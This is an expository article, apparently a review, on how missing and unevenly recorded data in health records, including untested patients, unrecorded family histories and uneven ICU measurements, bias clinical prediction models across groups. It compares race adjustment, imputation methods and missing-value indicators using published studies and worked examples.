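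The best check is to test everyone, as UK Biobank did when it took blood from its participants at enrolment. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, used those results to find people whose blood values indicated diabetes, kidney disease or anaemia but whose records showed no diagnosis or treatment. They trained one set of models on recorded diagnoses and another on the blood results, then used each to choose the 10% of people without a diagnosis who most needed a test. The models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with abnormal values.

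This is evidence that incomplete labels make a model worse, although it comes from volunteers rather than emergency patients. The effects on different groups were mixed. Training on blood results raised the model's detection of undiagnosed diabetes in non-white participants from 32% to 89% of cases, largely because it selected 74% of all non-white participants without a diagnosis for testing. Clinicians had recognised anaemia more often in non-white participants and in those from the most deprived areas, so undertesting does not always affect the groups one would expect.

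Blood results from a random sample of people may be enough to improve the labels. Jeong and colleagues used results from only 10% of the training participants. For diabetes and kidney disease, training directly on these results worked as well as a statistical correction, and for anaemia it worked better.

### The feedback loop

A biased model could make its own training data worse. If it gives a group low scores, clinicians may test that group less and so record fewer cases. When the hospital retrains the model on those records, the group's scores may fall further. In their 2022 paper, Chang and colleagues describe this loop as a possible harm.

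Whether the gap grows depends on how the hospital uses the scores. In the example with 60 and 40 recorded cases, the model estimated risks of 6% for group 1 and 4% for group 2. Suppose the hospital can run 1,000 tests a year. If it divides them between the groups in proportion to the scores, it again tests 600 people in group 1 and 400 in group 2, so the bias persists but does not grow. If it instead tests the patients with the highest scores first, group 1 gets all 1,000 tests. The next year's data then contain 100 cases in group 1 and none in group 2, and nothing in them would lead the retrained model to recommend testing anyone in group 2 again.

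In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) simulated this process with a lender that learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and that retrains its model 400 times. They proved that retraining only on accepted applicants can result in a model far from the one that complete data would produce, even if the applicants never change. Their alternative method estimates the highest and lowest plausible chance of repayment for each rejected applicant, based on similar people who got loans, and trains the model for the worst case. This method ended closer to the complete-data solution than Chang and Wiens's method, which was not designed for repeated retraining.

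None of these studies followed a hospital through repeated rounds of scoring, testing and retraining, so the loop in medicine remains a plausible hypothesis. To observe it, a hospital would have to record when a score changed a clinician's decision to test, and test a small random sample of patients regardless of their scores. The random tests would show how much illness the model was missing in each group and provide labels that the model had not influenced.

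## Family history that was never asked for or written down

A patient who was never asked about their relatives' health usually counts as having no affected relatives. Family history helps doctors decide who needs earlier cancer screening or a genetic test, and clinics store it as a list of relatives and their illnesses. Kiser, Elhanan and colleagues (2024) note in *Screening Familial Risk for Hereditary Breast and Ovarian Cancer* that these lists often leave out negative answers. An empty list can mean that the relatives were healthy, that nobody asked, that the patient didn't know or misunderstood the question, or that the answer is in a free-text comment. In all of these cases, software that searches the list finds no affected relative.

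The harm from a blank family history depends on how the software uses it. Suppose a clinic never asked 1,000 patients about their relatives, and 100 of them have a relative with a certain cancer, which doubles their own risk of it from 1% to 2%. A score that treats every blank as "no" gives all 1,000 patients a risk of 1%. It predicts 10 cancers when 11 are expected, which is only slightly too low overall, but it underestimates the risk of those 100 patients by half. A rule that refers patients to a genetics clinic only if their record lists an affected relative misses all 100.

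### Who has a family history on record

*Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* (Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients aged 25 to 60. Of these, 144,484 were at University of Utah Health and 377,621 at NYU Langone Health in New York. The table shows how many had any family history recorded in the coded fields, and how many had a family history of cancer recorded there.

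| Patients | Any family history, Utah | Any family history, New York | Cancer history, Utah | Cancer history, New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 71% | 69% | 43% | 34% |
| Black | 54% | 64% | 17% | 24% |
| Asian | 63% | 66% | 22% | 24% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 66% | 64% | 27% | 24% |
| Women | 72% | 72% | 43% | 35% |
| Men | 64% | 61% | 31% | 23% |
| English-speaking | 70% | 69% | 40% | 31% |
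| Spanish-speaking | 59% | 52% | 18% | 15% |

Some of the differences in cancer history may be real, because cancer is more common in some groups than in others. That is less likely to explain the gaps in the first two columns, which cover all illnesses. Chavez-Yenter and colleagues could not determine why entries were missing, but they suggest that some patients know less about their relatives' health and that conversations through an interpreter may be shorter.

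They also report that entries for White and English-speaking patients were more detailed. In Utah, 11.1% of White patients' entries named a type of cancer, compared with 5.7% of Black patients' entries. But the totals seem to include entries about other diseases, in which case these figures mostly show again that fewer Black patients had a cancer history on record. The main gap is in whether a cancer history was recorded at all. Entries that did name a cancer gave the relative's age at diagnosis at least as often for Black patients (14% in Utah and 22% in New York) as for White patients (11% and 19%), and more often for Spanish speakers than for English speakers.

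Both health systems use software that searches these fields for patients who meet national criteria for genetic evaluation, such as having a close relative who developed breast cancer before age 45. The software selected 7,340 patients in Utah and 21,913 in New York. In both places, the selected patients were more often White, non-Hispanic, female and English-speaking than patients overall.

A later study of the same two systems, *Incomplete Family History and Meeting Algorithmic Criteria for Genetic Evaluation* (Harris, Bather and colleagues, 2025), helps to show where patients drop out. It included only the 157,207 patients with a recorded family history of cancer. The last column below multiplies the results of the two studies and is approximate, because the studies grouped patients by race in slightly different ways.

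| Patients | With a recorded cancer history | Of those, met the criteria | Share of all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, Utah | 42.8% | 10.0% | 4.3% |
| Black, Utah | 17.3% | 10.6% | 1.8% |
| White, New York | 33.8% | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| Black, New York | 24.4% | 10.0% | 2.4% |

Among patients with a recorded cancer history, Black and White patients met the criteria about equally often, so almost all of the overall difference between them came from whether a history was recorded. Spanish speakers were less likely than English speakers to have a cancer history recorded and, when they had one, less likely to meet the criteria. In New York, 4.7% of Spanish speakers with a recorded cancer history met the criteria, compared with 10.6% of English speakers.

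Harris and colleagues conclude that incomplete records made no difference to who met the criteria in Utah and some difference in New York. This finding is narrow because they imputed only age, sex, race and language, and excluded everyone without a recorded cancer history (61% of patients in Utah and 73% in New York). They treated those blanks as missing data, while the software treats them as "no".

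### Asking the patient

Kiser and colleagues compared health records with patients' own answers at a health system in Nevada. Patients completed a seven-question form about relatives with breast, ovarian or bowel cancer, on which a single "yes" is enough to suggest a referral. Of 1,527 patients, 883 answered "yes" at least once. The researchers could identify only 352 of those 883 (40%) from the health records, even though they searched free-text comments as well as coded fields.

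The 40% figure may not apply to other patients. Only 22% of those invited answered the questions, and people with cancer in the family were probably more willing to answer. But the invitations went to volunteers in a genetic study, whose records contained a median of 17 personal or family history assessments, compared with 4 for all patients. More family history may well be missing from the records of people who visit less often.

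Access to care seems to strongly affect whether family history is recorded. Among the 835,727 patients in the wider study, 5.0% of those with private insurance met the family history criteria according to their records, compared with 0.5% of those who had only ever paid for their own care. Differences in age may explain part of this gap, but a tenfold difference is too large to reflect relatives' health alone.

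The date of a family history entry also matters when training a model. Kiser and colleagues found 3,719 cases in which a patient and a relative had the same type of cancer. In half of them, staff had entered the relative's cancer only after the patient's own diagnosis, and in another 12% on the same day. In a model trained without regard to dates, family history would predict cancer partly because a cancer diagnosis prompts doctors to ask about the family.

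Reading free-text comments recovers much of the family history missing from coded fields. In Nevada, 71% of the affected relatives appeared only in comments. *Identifying Patients Who Meet Criteria for Genetic Testing of Hereditary Cancers* (2022) reports that, in a test set of 100 patients, software found 29% of eligible patients when it used only coded fields and 95% when it also read the comments. However, all 100 patients had some family history on record. Bradshaw, Kawamoto and colleagues conclude in *Enhanced family history-based algorithms increase the identification of individuals meeting criteria* that better algorithms find more eligible patients but would not reduce disparities on their own.

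Patients can supply the missing entries, much as self-reported conditions helped the diabetes model that Zink and colleagues tested in All of Us. *Feasibility of an electronic patient facing cancer family history tool* describes a trial in medically underserved groups, in which 94% of people who started an online form finished it. Their answers led to the same risk category as a genetic counsellor's interview in 70% of cases with one scoring method and 84% with another. Interviews in *Literacy-adapted, electronic family history assessment for genetics referral in primary care* (2022) help explain the errors, as people often had to ask a relative for the information and some wanted an "I don't know" option.

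Online forms also miss people who never respond. *Digital innovation for cancer risk assessment allows large-scale service redevelopment* (2024) describes a regional genetics service in the UK that found it served too few people of non-white ethnicity compared with the census. The service now plans to telephone people who do not return the form.

### The same answer, weighted by race

A developer who can't collect better family histories could let the model treat the same entry differently for different groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson tested this for colorectal cancer in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (2024). They used data from the Southern Community Cohort Study, which recruited participants between 2002 and 2009, mainly at community health centres in 12 southeastern US states. The analysis covers 77,836 adults aged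 40 to 74 who had not had colorectal cancer, 69% Black and the rest White.

Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a parent or sibling with colorectal cancer (5.9% compared with 8.4%) and more likely to answer "don't know" (7.2% compared with 4.4%). Yet a slightly higher proportion of Black participants developed the disease within ten years (1.5% compared with 1.3%). The main analysis combined "don't know" with "no".

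The researchers fitted two logistic regressions with the same standard inputs, such as age, smoking and past colonoscopy. The race-blind model left out race, while the race-adjusted model added a term for being Black and another that let the weight of family history differ by race. The table gives the odds of cancer relative to those of a White participant with no known family history and otherwise identical inputs.

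| Participant | Race-blind model | Race-adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| White, no known family history | 1 | 1 |
| White, affected relative | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no known family history | 1 | 1.38 |
| Black, affected relative | 1.26 | 1.40 |

Family history predicted cancer in White participants but hardly at all in Black participants, and the race-blind model gave it a single intermediate weight that fit neither group. That model also underestimated cancer risk among Black participants and overestimated it among White participants, which the race-adjusted model largely corrected. Adjusting for race raised the Black share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. If a clinic offered screening to that half, about 8 in every 100 places would move from White to Black participants.

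The models were equally poor at ranking people within each group. The AUC rose from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants and from 0.612 to 0.613 for White participants. The main benefit was in the comparison between groups, which these AUCs do not measure.

The adjustment can also disadvantage Black participants who do have an affected relative, which the overall figures don't show. A Black participant who reports an affected relative gets almost the same score as one who doesn't, and has 22% lower predicted odds than a White participant with the same answer. If the report is accurate, the score barely reflects a good reason for earlier screening.

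### Is it really data quality?

Zink and colleagues attribute the weak result for Black participants largely to under-reporting of family history. Participants may not have known about a relative's cancer. A clinician's failure to ask cannot explain the under-reporting, because everyone in this cohort answered the same questions.

However, under-reporting alone should have had only a small effect. If everyone who reports an affected relative is right, those people still have the higher risk, and the unreported cases only slightly raise the risk in the much larger "no" group. If an affected relative truly multiplies the risk by 1.8 for both Black and White participants, about 96% of the Black participants with no known family history would need to have an affected relative to produce the observed difference. Even at the edge of the confidence interval, 18% would need to have one, more than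 twice the share of White participants who reported one.

Something else must therefore contribute. Some people may have reported a relative's cancer wrongly, or those who knew of a family history may have had polyps removed before they became cancerous. Chance may also have exaggerated the difference. The researchers repeated the analysis with "don't know" as a separate answer, with other definitions of the outcome, and with income, education and insurance added. Family history remained more predictive for White participants each time, which makes the pattern more credible but doesn't identify its cause.

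The higher odds for Black participants without a known family history (1.38) are even harder to attribute to gaps in family history. Zink and colleagues point to unequal screening, access to care and environment. These higher odds probably account for most of the change in who counts as high-risk, since they apply to 94% of Black participants. The study is good evidence that leaving out race can make a model underestimate risk for Black patients, but much weaker evidence that including race corrects for poor data.

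### The dispute over race as an input

The argument for including race is that a race-blind model isn't neutral when the data are worse for one group. In a 2023 preprint of the colorectal study, Zink and colleagues stress that their argument is about how structural racism affects medical data and does not treat race as biological. They also recommend collecting better data, either alongside race adjustment or instead of it.

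Critics cite many race adjustments that did harm. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) warned in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that race-adjusted tools may direct attention and resources towards white patients. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) reviews examples, including a formula that raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16%, which delayed diagnoses and access to transplants. The colorectal adjustment works in the opposite direction for most Black patients, so it does not necessarily cause the same harm.

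People may come to treat a statistical correction as a biological fact, as happened with lung tests. A 1974 study found a 13% difference in lung function between Black and White asbestos workers without properly accounting for their living conditions. According to Horsfall and colleagues, manufacturers then built a version of that difference into equipment around the world. Clinicians using a cancer score decades from now might likewise assume that family history matters less in Black people, even though the original problem was in a questionnaire.

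Race is also an imprecise measure of data quality. A model that uses it makes the same correction for a Black patient with a carefully documented family history and one whom nobody asked, and no correction for a White patient who was adopted and knows nothing about their relatives. The gap between White and Black patients in recorded cancer history was 26 percentage points in Utah and 9 in New York, so a correction learned in one system would be wrong in the other. The correction would become outdated if a clinic started asking every patient about family history. The model also needs each patient's race, which records may omit or get wrong.

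A model that gives different scores to two patients who differ only in race may also be open to legal challenge as discriminatory, however well it predicts. The question hardly arises in France and the Netherlands, which often prohibit the collection of data on race, according to Horsfall and colleagues.

Removing race can also do harm. In one study of US surgeons cited in their review, switching to race-neutral lung tests reduced lung cancer surgery referrals for hypothetical Black patients from 79% to 53%. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality concluded in 2024 that the benefits and risks of removing race depend on the clinical setting. The expert panel behind the GUIDE guidance advises against removing race before checking the effects.

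### Measuring the problem directly

*Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (2025) advises developers always to ask whether data on social conditions could supplement or replace race. Some evidence suggests that direct measures can partly replace it. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) tested this with models of lung function. In a US survey, adding race to a model that included height reduced the average error for Black participants by 29.5%. When the model also included sitting height, waist circumference and immigration status, adding race reduced the error by only 10.7%. In UK Biobank the reduction fell from 47.4% to 24.8%, so race still carried a lot of information that the other inputs lacked. However, the other inputs were mostly body measurements, and none measured the quality of the data.

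The American Heart Association's PREVENT model replaced race with other inputs, including medication history and neighbourhood deprivation. Horsfall and colleagues report that it predicted heart disease about as well as the previous model but cut the share of Black adults classed as high-risk from 10.9% to 5.1%. Some cardiologists fear that fewer Black adults will get preventive drugs. The earlier model had overestimated risk for most patients, so part of the fall may be a correction.

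Direct measures can also be missing, and social facts often are. In a diabetes study that Horsfall and colleagues describe, housing stability strongly predicted hospital admission but was missing from the records of 58% of patients.

The record may already contain useful measures of the quality of family history data, such as how many times staff assessed the patient's history or whether they used an interpreter. A developer could let the weight of a family history entry depend on these measures and then test whether race still improves the predictions. The colorectal study did not run this test. Its check with income, education and insurance seems to have let those factors change a person's overall risk, but not the weight given to a reported family history.

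Clinics could also record "asked, no affected relatives", "asked, doesn't know" and "not asked" as three separate entries, each with a date. A model could then distinguish patients who weren't asked from those who were, whatever their race, and the clinic would have a list of people to ask.

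## Intensive care: who is measured, and how gaps are filled

Many researchers study gaps in intensive care records, largely because one big collection is public. These records should have few gaps, since staff measure patients more often in intensive care than almost anywhere else in a hospital. The collection, MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), holds records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, without identifying details. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintains it, and researchers can use it after taking a course on research with human subjects and signing a data agreement. MIMIC-III covers more than 40,000 patients treated between 2001 and 2012, and MIMIC-IV covers 73,140 intensive care stays between 2008 and 2019.

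*Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* (Shi, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) describes MIMIC-III as the most frequently used dataset of its kind. Its data come from one hospital, so the habits of that hospital's doctors and nurses affect a great deal of medical AI.

### Who gets measured

A bedside monitor tracks heart rate and oxygen continuously, but MIMIC-III holds only the readings that a nurse verified, roughly one an hour. Doctors order laboratory tests when they see a need. Both kinds of entry partly reflect how worried the staff were.

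Agniel, Kohane and Weber found in 2018 that, for most common laboratory tests, whether and when a doctor ordered the test predicted three-year survival, regardless of the result (summarised in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026). *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) cites the same study as evidence that having had a test can be more informative than its result. For example, a patient with a normal blood count is probably in more danger if a worried doctor ordered the test at three in the morning than if it was part of a routine morning round.

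Shi and colleagues examined whether staff measure some groups more often than others. They studied 23,426 adults who spent more than 24 hours in intensive care and had an arterial line, a thin tube that measures blood pressure inside an artery. They adjusted for factors such as age, insurance and language, and for two scores of illness severity. SOFA rates how badly the patient's organs are failing, and SAPS II estimates the risk of death. The table gives adjusted averages for the first 24 hours.

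| Measurement | White patients | Black patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure readings | 34.2 | 32.8 | −4% |
| Oxygen readings | 30.6 | 28.8 | −6% |
| Temperature readings | 11.7 | 9.7 | −18% |
| Haematocrit tests (red blood cells) | 2.75 | 2.49 | −9% |
| Hours without an oxygen reading | 2.6 | 3.1 | +19% |

Hispanic patients had 32.4 blood pressure readings, slightly fewer than Black patients. Men had about one more temperature reading than women (12.2 compared with 11.3). Patients aged 65 and over had more temperature readings than those aged 18 to 30 (12.2 compared with 9.7), but older patients had fewer laboratory tests. Apart from haematocrit, laboratory testing showed no consistent pattern by race.

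Most of these differences would barely affect a model that uses the latest reading, since Black patients still had more than one oxygen reading an hour. Temperature could matter more because staff recorded it less than once every two hours, so having almost a fifth fewer readings makes the latest value noticeably older.

The adjustment for severity is also weaker than it seems. Both scores are based partly on vital signs and blood tests, so a patient with fewer measurements has fewer chances to show an abnormal result and may seem less ill. SAPS II also counts age, so an 80-year-old and a 25-year-old with the same score are not equally ill. In the database, 25,606 patients had no arterial line, more than the study included. Inserting a line is a decision about care, and any group difference in who gets one would not show up in this study.

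The reason for admission may explain part of the pattern. Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, studied tests for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen and which doctors use to recognise septic shock. Among 15,601 adults with sepsis in MIMIC-IV, patients with planned admissions had 70% more lactate tests per day than other patients. A fifth of White patients had a planned admission, compared with 11% of non-White patients. Shi and colleagues accounted for the type of admission only as one component of the SAPS II total, so some of the racial differences they found may come from closer monitoring after planned surgery.

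Pradhan and colleagues adjusted for factors including planned admission, SOFA score, other illnesses and the source of infection. After this adjustment, Black patients' odds of having a lactate test on the first day were 1.19 times those of White patients (95% interval 1.06 to 1.34). If 60% of White patients had the test, about 64% of Black patients would. First-day testing showed no clear difference for Asian or Hispanic patients, women, or people with limited English. Over the whole stay, women had 6% fewer tests per day than men (interval 2% to 10%), and tests per day did not differ clearly by race.

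The extra first-day testing of Black patients may have been appropriate. Median lactate was higher in non-White patients (2.5 compared with 2.2), which suggests that some were sicker than their scores showed. The results need some caution because the published description of the patients lists nobody without a first-day lactate value, which is hard to reconcile with an analysis of who lacked one.

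In this one hospital, Black patients had fewer temperature readings but slightly more initial lactate tests, so a developer can't assume that one group gets fewer measurements of every kind.

### What the records cannot separate

Shahin and colleagues proved that, under assumptions that fit most such data, hospital records alone do not contain enough information to separate the patient's condition from the staff's decisions. They analysed two strategies.

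One strategy works within a single dataset and divides a test's predictive power between its result and the decision to order it. The proof assumes that every patient has some chance of getting the test and some chance of not getting it, and that the decision may depend on the substance the test measures. Under these assumptions, the untested patients' results could follow almost any pattern without contradicting the records. The invented town with 300 untested uninsured people was a small example, because three different levels of illness fitted its data equally well. In another small example, Shahin and colleagues constructed two versions of the untested patients, both consistent with the records. The test and the decision to order it together carry 0.247 bits of information about the outcome in one version and 0.556 bits in the other.

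Analysts often enter an impossible number, such as −1, for a lactate test that nobody ordered. The lactate column then also records who had the test, which is easy to overlook. If doctors order lactate mainly when they suspect sepsis, the column will predict death even if the measured values add nothing.

The other strategy compares hospitals. Practice varies between them and biology presumably does not, so a relationship that holds everywhere looks biological. Let Y be the outcome, Z* the patient's true condition and E the hospital. The claim that biology is the same everywhere, which Shahin and colleagues call biological invariance, is

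P(Y | Z*, E) = P(Y | Z*)

Nobody observes Z*. Researchers have only Z, a summary of the record such as a model's high-risk flag. The worked example uses deliberately simple numbers. At both hospitals, the flag catches 90% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients, and 80% of patients with sepsis die, compared with 20% of other patients. The hospitals differ only in how many patients have sepsis.

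| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 300 | 700 |
| Patients with a high-risk flag | 340 | 660 |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 270 (79%) | 630 (95%) |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 230 | 510 |
| Death rate among flagged patients | 67.6% | 77.3% |

The death rate among flagged patients is 20% plus 0.6 times the share who really have sepsis. That share is higher at hospital 2, so the death rate among its flagged patients is 9.6 percentage points higher, although sepsis is equally deadly at both hospitals.

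Suppose instead that the flag is always right and hospital 2 gives worse care. With 340 and 660 true cases and death rates of 67.6% and 77.3%, the records would be identical to those under the original explanation. Moving a patient with sepsis from hospital 1 to hospital 2 doesn't change the risk of death under the original explanation, but raises it by 9.6 percentage points under the alternative. With records from a million more patients, we could measure the gap more precisely but still couldn't tell which explanation is true.

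Shahin and colleagues prove that this ambiguity arises whenever the underlying biology is the same across hospitals but patients with the same summary have different outcomes. When the true condition is either present or absent, this happens if the share of patients who have it differs between hospitals, the summary is imperfect and the condition affects the outcome. The ambiguity can remain even when outcomes match between hospitals, because differences in care can cancel out within each group of patients with the same summary.

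The proof also assumes that the test and the summary can affect the outcome only through the patient's condition. That is doubtful in intensive care, where a high lactate result leads to treatment. Shahin and colleagues acknowledge that the problem then takes a different form. They also assume that the summary makes the same errors at every hospital, but dropping this assumption would only make the two explanations harder to tell apart.

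Several kinds of extra data would help:

- A test that every patient gets, with the same method at every hospital, would settle the question if it captured everything about the patient's condition that affects the outcome.
- Two imperfect tests for every patient would be enough if their errors were unrelated, the condition was simply present or absent, and the hospitals had different shares of patients with it.
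- An outside estimate of the flag's error rate would narrow the possibilities. In the example, differences in who has sepsis could explain the whole gap only if the flag was wrong for at least 6.3% of patients.
- Randomised or protocol-driven changes in who gets a test would supply variation that does not depend on a doctor's suspicion.

The comparison between hospitals is only partly about missing data, because every patient in the example has a flag and the ambiguity comes from errors in those flags. Testing everyone would remove the ambiguity caused by doctors' decisions about whom to test, but an imprecise test would still produce errors. The result also concerns explaining deaths, and a model can still predict them well from a mixture of illness and staff behaviour as long as that mixture stays the same.

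### Five ways to fill a blank

Most developers fill the empty field with a value without trying to separate the two. In this invented example, a unit has lactate results for six patients in group 1, who average 2, and two in group 2, who average 5. Two more patients in group 2 had no test today. One is very ill, with a heart rate of 120, a true lactate of 6 and a result of 3 from yesterday. The other is stable, with a heart rate of 90, a true lactate of 2 and no earlier result. Among the patients with results, lactate rises by about 1 for every 10 heartbeats a minute above 70, give or take 1.

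| Method | Very ill patient (true value 6) | Stable patient (true value 2) | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population mean | 2.75 | 2.75 | Untested patients resemble the average tested patient |
| Group mean | 5 | 5 | Untested patients resemble tested patients in their own group |
| Last value | 3 | None available | Nothing has changed since the last test |
| Multiple imputation | 4, 5 and 6 | 1, 2 and 3 | Patients with the same heart rate have similar lactate, tested or not |
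| Population mean with a missing-value indicator | 2.75, "not tested" | 2.75, "not tested" | A missing test will mean the same in future as it did in training |

Suppose that doctors worry about values above 4. Filling in the population mean leaves the very ill patient unflagged, because most of the results in that mean come from the healthier group. Filling in the group mean flags that patient but also wrongly flags the stable one. Carrying forward yesterday's result misses the deterioration since then.

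Multiple imputation uses the patient's other data to draw several plausible values for the missing one. The model makes a prediction with each and averages them, so the final score reflects the uncertainty. It does best here only because heart rate predicted lactate well. If the very ill patient had a heart rate of 80 because of a drug that slows the heart, the lactate estimate would be 1.

The indicator lets the model treat a filled-in 2.75 differently from a measured one. If untested patients in the training data mostly recovered, the model would lower the predicted risk for both patients, including the one in danger.

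### Similar accuracy, different patients

Jeanselme and colleagues tested how such choices affect different groups. They compared four methods: the population median, multiple imputation, multiple imputation that also uses group membership, and the third method with missing-value indicators added. They then trained a logistic regression on each completed dataset.

Their simulation had 10,000 patients in a majority group and 100 in a minority group, and illness presented differently in the two. Every patient had one measurement, and some lacked a second. The researchers created the gaps in three ways and ran 100 simulations.

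| Cause of the gaps | Who has gaps | Effect on the minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Poor access to care | Minority | Using group membership in the imputation gave the smallest gap in AUC, and adding indicators made results worse |
| Testing guidelines designed for the majority | Minority | Imputation worked better without group membership |
| Doctors record only results they expect to be abnormal | Majority | Group membership made no clear difference, and indicators helped |

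When poor access caused the gaps, the minority's AUC differed by about 0.1 depending on whether the imputation used group membership. The AUC for the whole population hardly changed, since the minority made up only 1% of it. A developer who compared only the overall figures would have had no reason to prefer either method.

Standard advice is to include more information in the imputation, such as group membership, because this makes it more plausible that the data are missing at random. The simulation with unsuitable guidelines is a counterexample. Jeanselme and colleagues suggest that the extra input may have added noise, which is reasonable with only 100 patients to learn from.

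They then used data from 36,296 adults in MIMIC-III to predict who would die in the week after their first day, based on 67 laboratory tests. The AUC was 0.748 with median imputation, 0.742 with multiple imputation and 0.738 when the multiple imputation also used group membership. These differences are within the margin of error. Adding indicators raised the AUC to 0.786.

To see who would benefit, the researchers imagined a hospital giving extra care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk. Compared with ordinary multiple imputation, using group membership to fill gaps halved the priority given to Black patients and doubled the gap in missed high-risk cases, to their disadvantage. The same method gave the smallest gap between women and men. With every method, women were more likely than men to get priority, yet the model also missed more of the women who died.

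The figures for Black patients probably rest on few deaths, so the direction of the effect could easily differ in another sample. The test set held a tenth of the patients, or about 3,600. Black patients made up 6.5% of Shi's MIMIC cohort, and a similar share here would be about 240 people, most of whom survived. The more secure finding is that the choice of method for filling gaps can change who gets care even when overall accuracy stays the same, so developers have to check several methods group by group. Jeanselme and colleagues recommend this check, along with finding out why the data are missing.

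### Deleting data and restoring it

Comparing imputation methods doesn't show how much harm the gaps themselves do, because nobody knows what the missing entries would have contained. Researchers can get around this by deleting entries from fairly complete records, or by restoring entries that staff added later.

In *Mining for Equitable Health*, Getzen, Ungar and colleagues (2022) deleted entries from intensive care records to imitate different levels of access to care, then measured how well models predicted disease. Their main innovation was to delete related entries together. For example, a real record usually has information on both diabetes and insulin or on neither, as Getzen and Long explained in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

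Suppose every patient with diabetes has both a diagnosis and an insulin prescription on record, and a researcher deletes half of all entries. If the deletions are independent, 25% of these patients lose both entries, and a model can still recognise the other 75%. If the two entries are always deleted together, 50% lose both. Getzen and colleagues found that linked deletions did more damage than random ones, so earlier tests with random gaps probably understated the problem.

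They also found that missing data harmed predictions more in groups that tend to have less access to care. Getzen and Long told Penn LDI that the effect was worse for Black patients than for White patients, and that disparities were strong in predicting high blood pressure and diabetes.

In *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, Teeple, Smith and colleagues restored data instead and found almost no racial difference. They studied a version of TriageGO, a tool that helps emergency staff decide who needs care first. It uses age, sex, vital signs, the main complaint, how the patient arrived and the "problem list", where clinicians record a patient's conditions. A condition nobody entered on this list looks the same as one the patient doesn't have.

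The data covered 61,782 visits to Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore in 2016 and 2017. Teeple and colleagues trained the model on problem lists from triage. They tested it on those lists and on the lists from the end of the visit, including any hospital stay. The table shows the results for predicting hospital admission.

| Measure | Black patients, list at triage | Black patients, later list | White patients, list at triage | White patients, later list |
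|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with an empty list | 36% | 24% | 36% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Admissions the model missed | 42% | 27% | 39% | 23% |
| False alarms among other visits | 20% | 23% | 26% | 32% |

Fuller problem lists improved the AUC by almost the same amount for Black and White patients. Other measures changed slightly more for White patients, whose false alarms rose by 5 points, compared with 3 for Black patients. Teeple and colleagues conclude that gaps in the problem list are unlikely to cause large racial disparities in this model.

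The experiment could restore only conditions that clinicians eventually wrote down, so conditions that were never listed had no effect on the result. Empty lists were equally common in the two groups at triage but more common among Black patients by the end of the visit, so the restoration filled fewer of their gaps. More Black patients left before anyone saw them (15.1% compared with 12.6%), and more went home from the emergency department (61.9% compared with 51.6%), which gave staff less time to add to their lists.

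The measured improvement may also be too large. Admitted patients spend longer with doctors, who record more diagnoses, so a longer final list partly indicates that the patient was admitted. Teeple and colleagues repeated the test without updating sepsis and acute kidney injury, two conditions that often begin during a stay, and the results hardly changed. But a long-standing condition that staff recorded only because the patient was admitted would give the same false advantage.

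Both studies found that a missing medical history makes predictions worse for everyone. Their results on race differ but are compatible, because the experiments were set up differently. Getzen and colleagues predicted diagnoses such as diabetes, for which earlier diagnoses and drugs are the main clues. TriageGO also had vital signs and a complaint for every patient in the study, which limits how much a gap in the history can matter. In the deletion experiment, the researchers could make the gaps as severe as they chose, while the restoration experiment could measure only gaps that one hospital later filled.

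Deletion also has a limitation, since it treats the original records as complete. If MIMIC already lacks more of some patients' histories than others', the records are unequal from the start, and the experiment can't show by how much. Neither study measured what happens to patients whose illness no clinic ever recorded.

### When a blank is a useful signal

Predictions often improve when a model's inputs include indicators of which values are missing. Adding these indicators produced the largest gain in Jeanselme's MIMIC experiment. Shi and colleagues predicted deaths in the next 12 hours from how often staff had measured each patient, without using the results, and reached an AUC of 0.76. The measured values alone gave 0.85 and the two together 0.86, an increase that could be due to chance. The values therefore already contained much of the predictive information in the measurement pattern.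 Indicators are likely to help more when many values are missing.

Despite their limit result, Shahin and colleagues also accept that missing-value indicators can predict well. They point to CONCERN, a warning system that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate from how nurses document their observations. A nurse who checks a patient more often than the routine requires may have noticed something that no field in the record captures. Researchers have evaluated CONCERN in a randomised trial across several sites.

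The signal becomes misleading when a missing test means different things for different patients. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people with a serious condition, which becomes obvious within days whether or not they were tested. Doctors test 10% of the healthy patients in both groups, but 80% of the ill patients in group 1 and only 40% in group 2.

| Patients without a test | Group 1 | Group 2 |
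|---|---|---|
| Number | 830 | 870 |
| Of these, ill | 20 | 60 |
| True risk | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| Risk predicted from a shared indicator | 4.7% | 4.7% |

A model that gives the indicator the same weight for everyone assigns all untested patients a risk of 4.7%. This is too high for group 1 and too low for group 2, where doctors had already overlooked ill patients. Letting the weight differ by group would correct the figures in this example, because the outcome eventually shows who was ill. It would not work if the label depended on the test, as it did for the untested emergency patients who were counted as healthy.

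Teeple's doctoral dissertation, *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance* (2023), reports a real case involving a palliative care model. None of the methods used to handle missing data removed the disparities between groups, and missing-value indicators produced the largest disparities.

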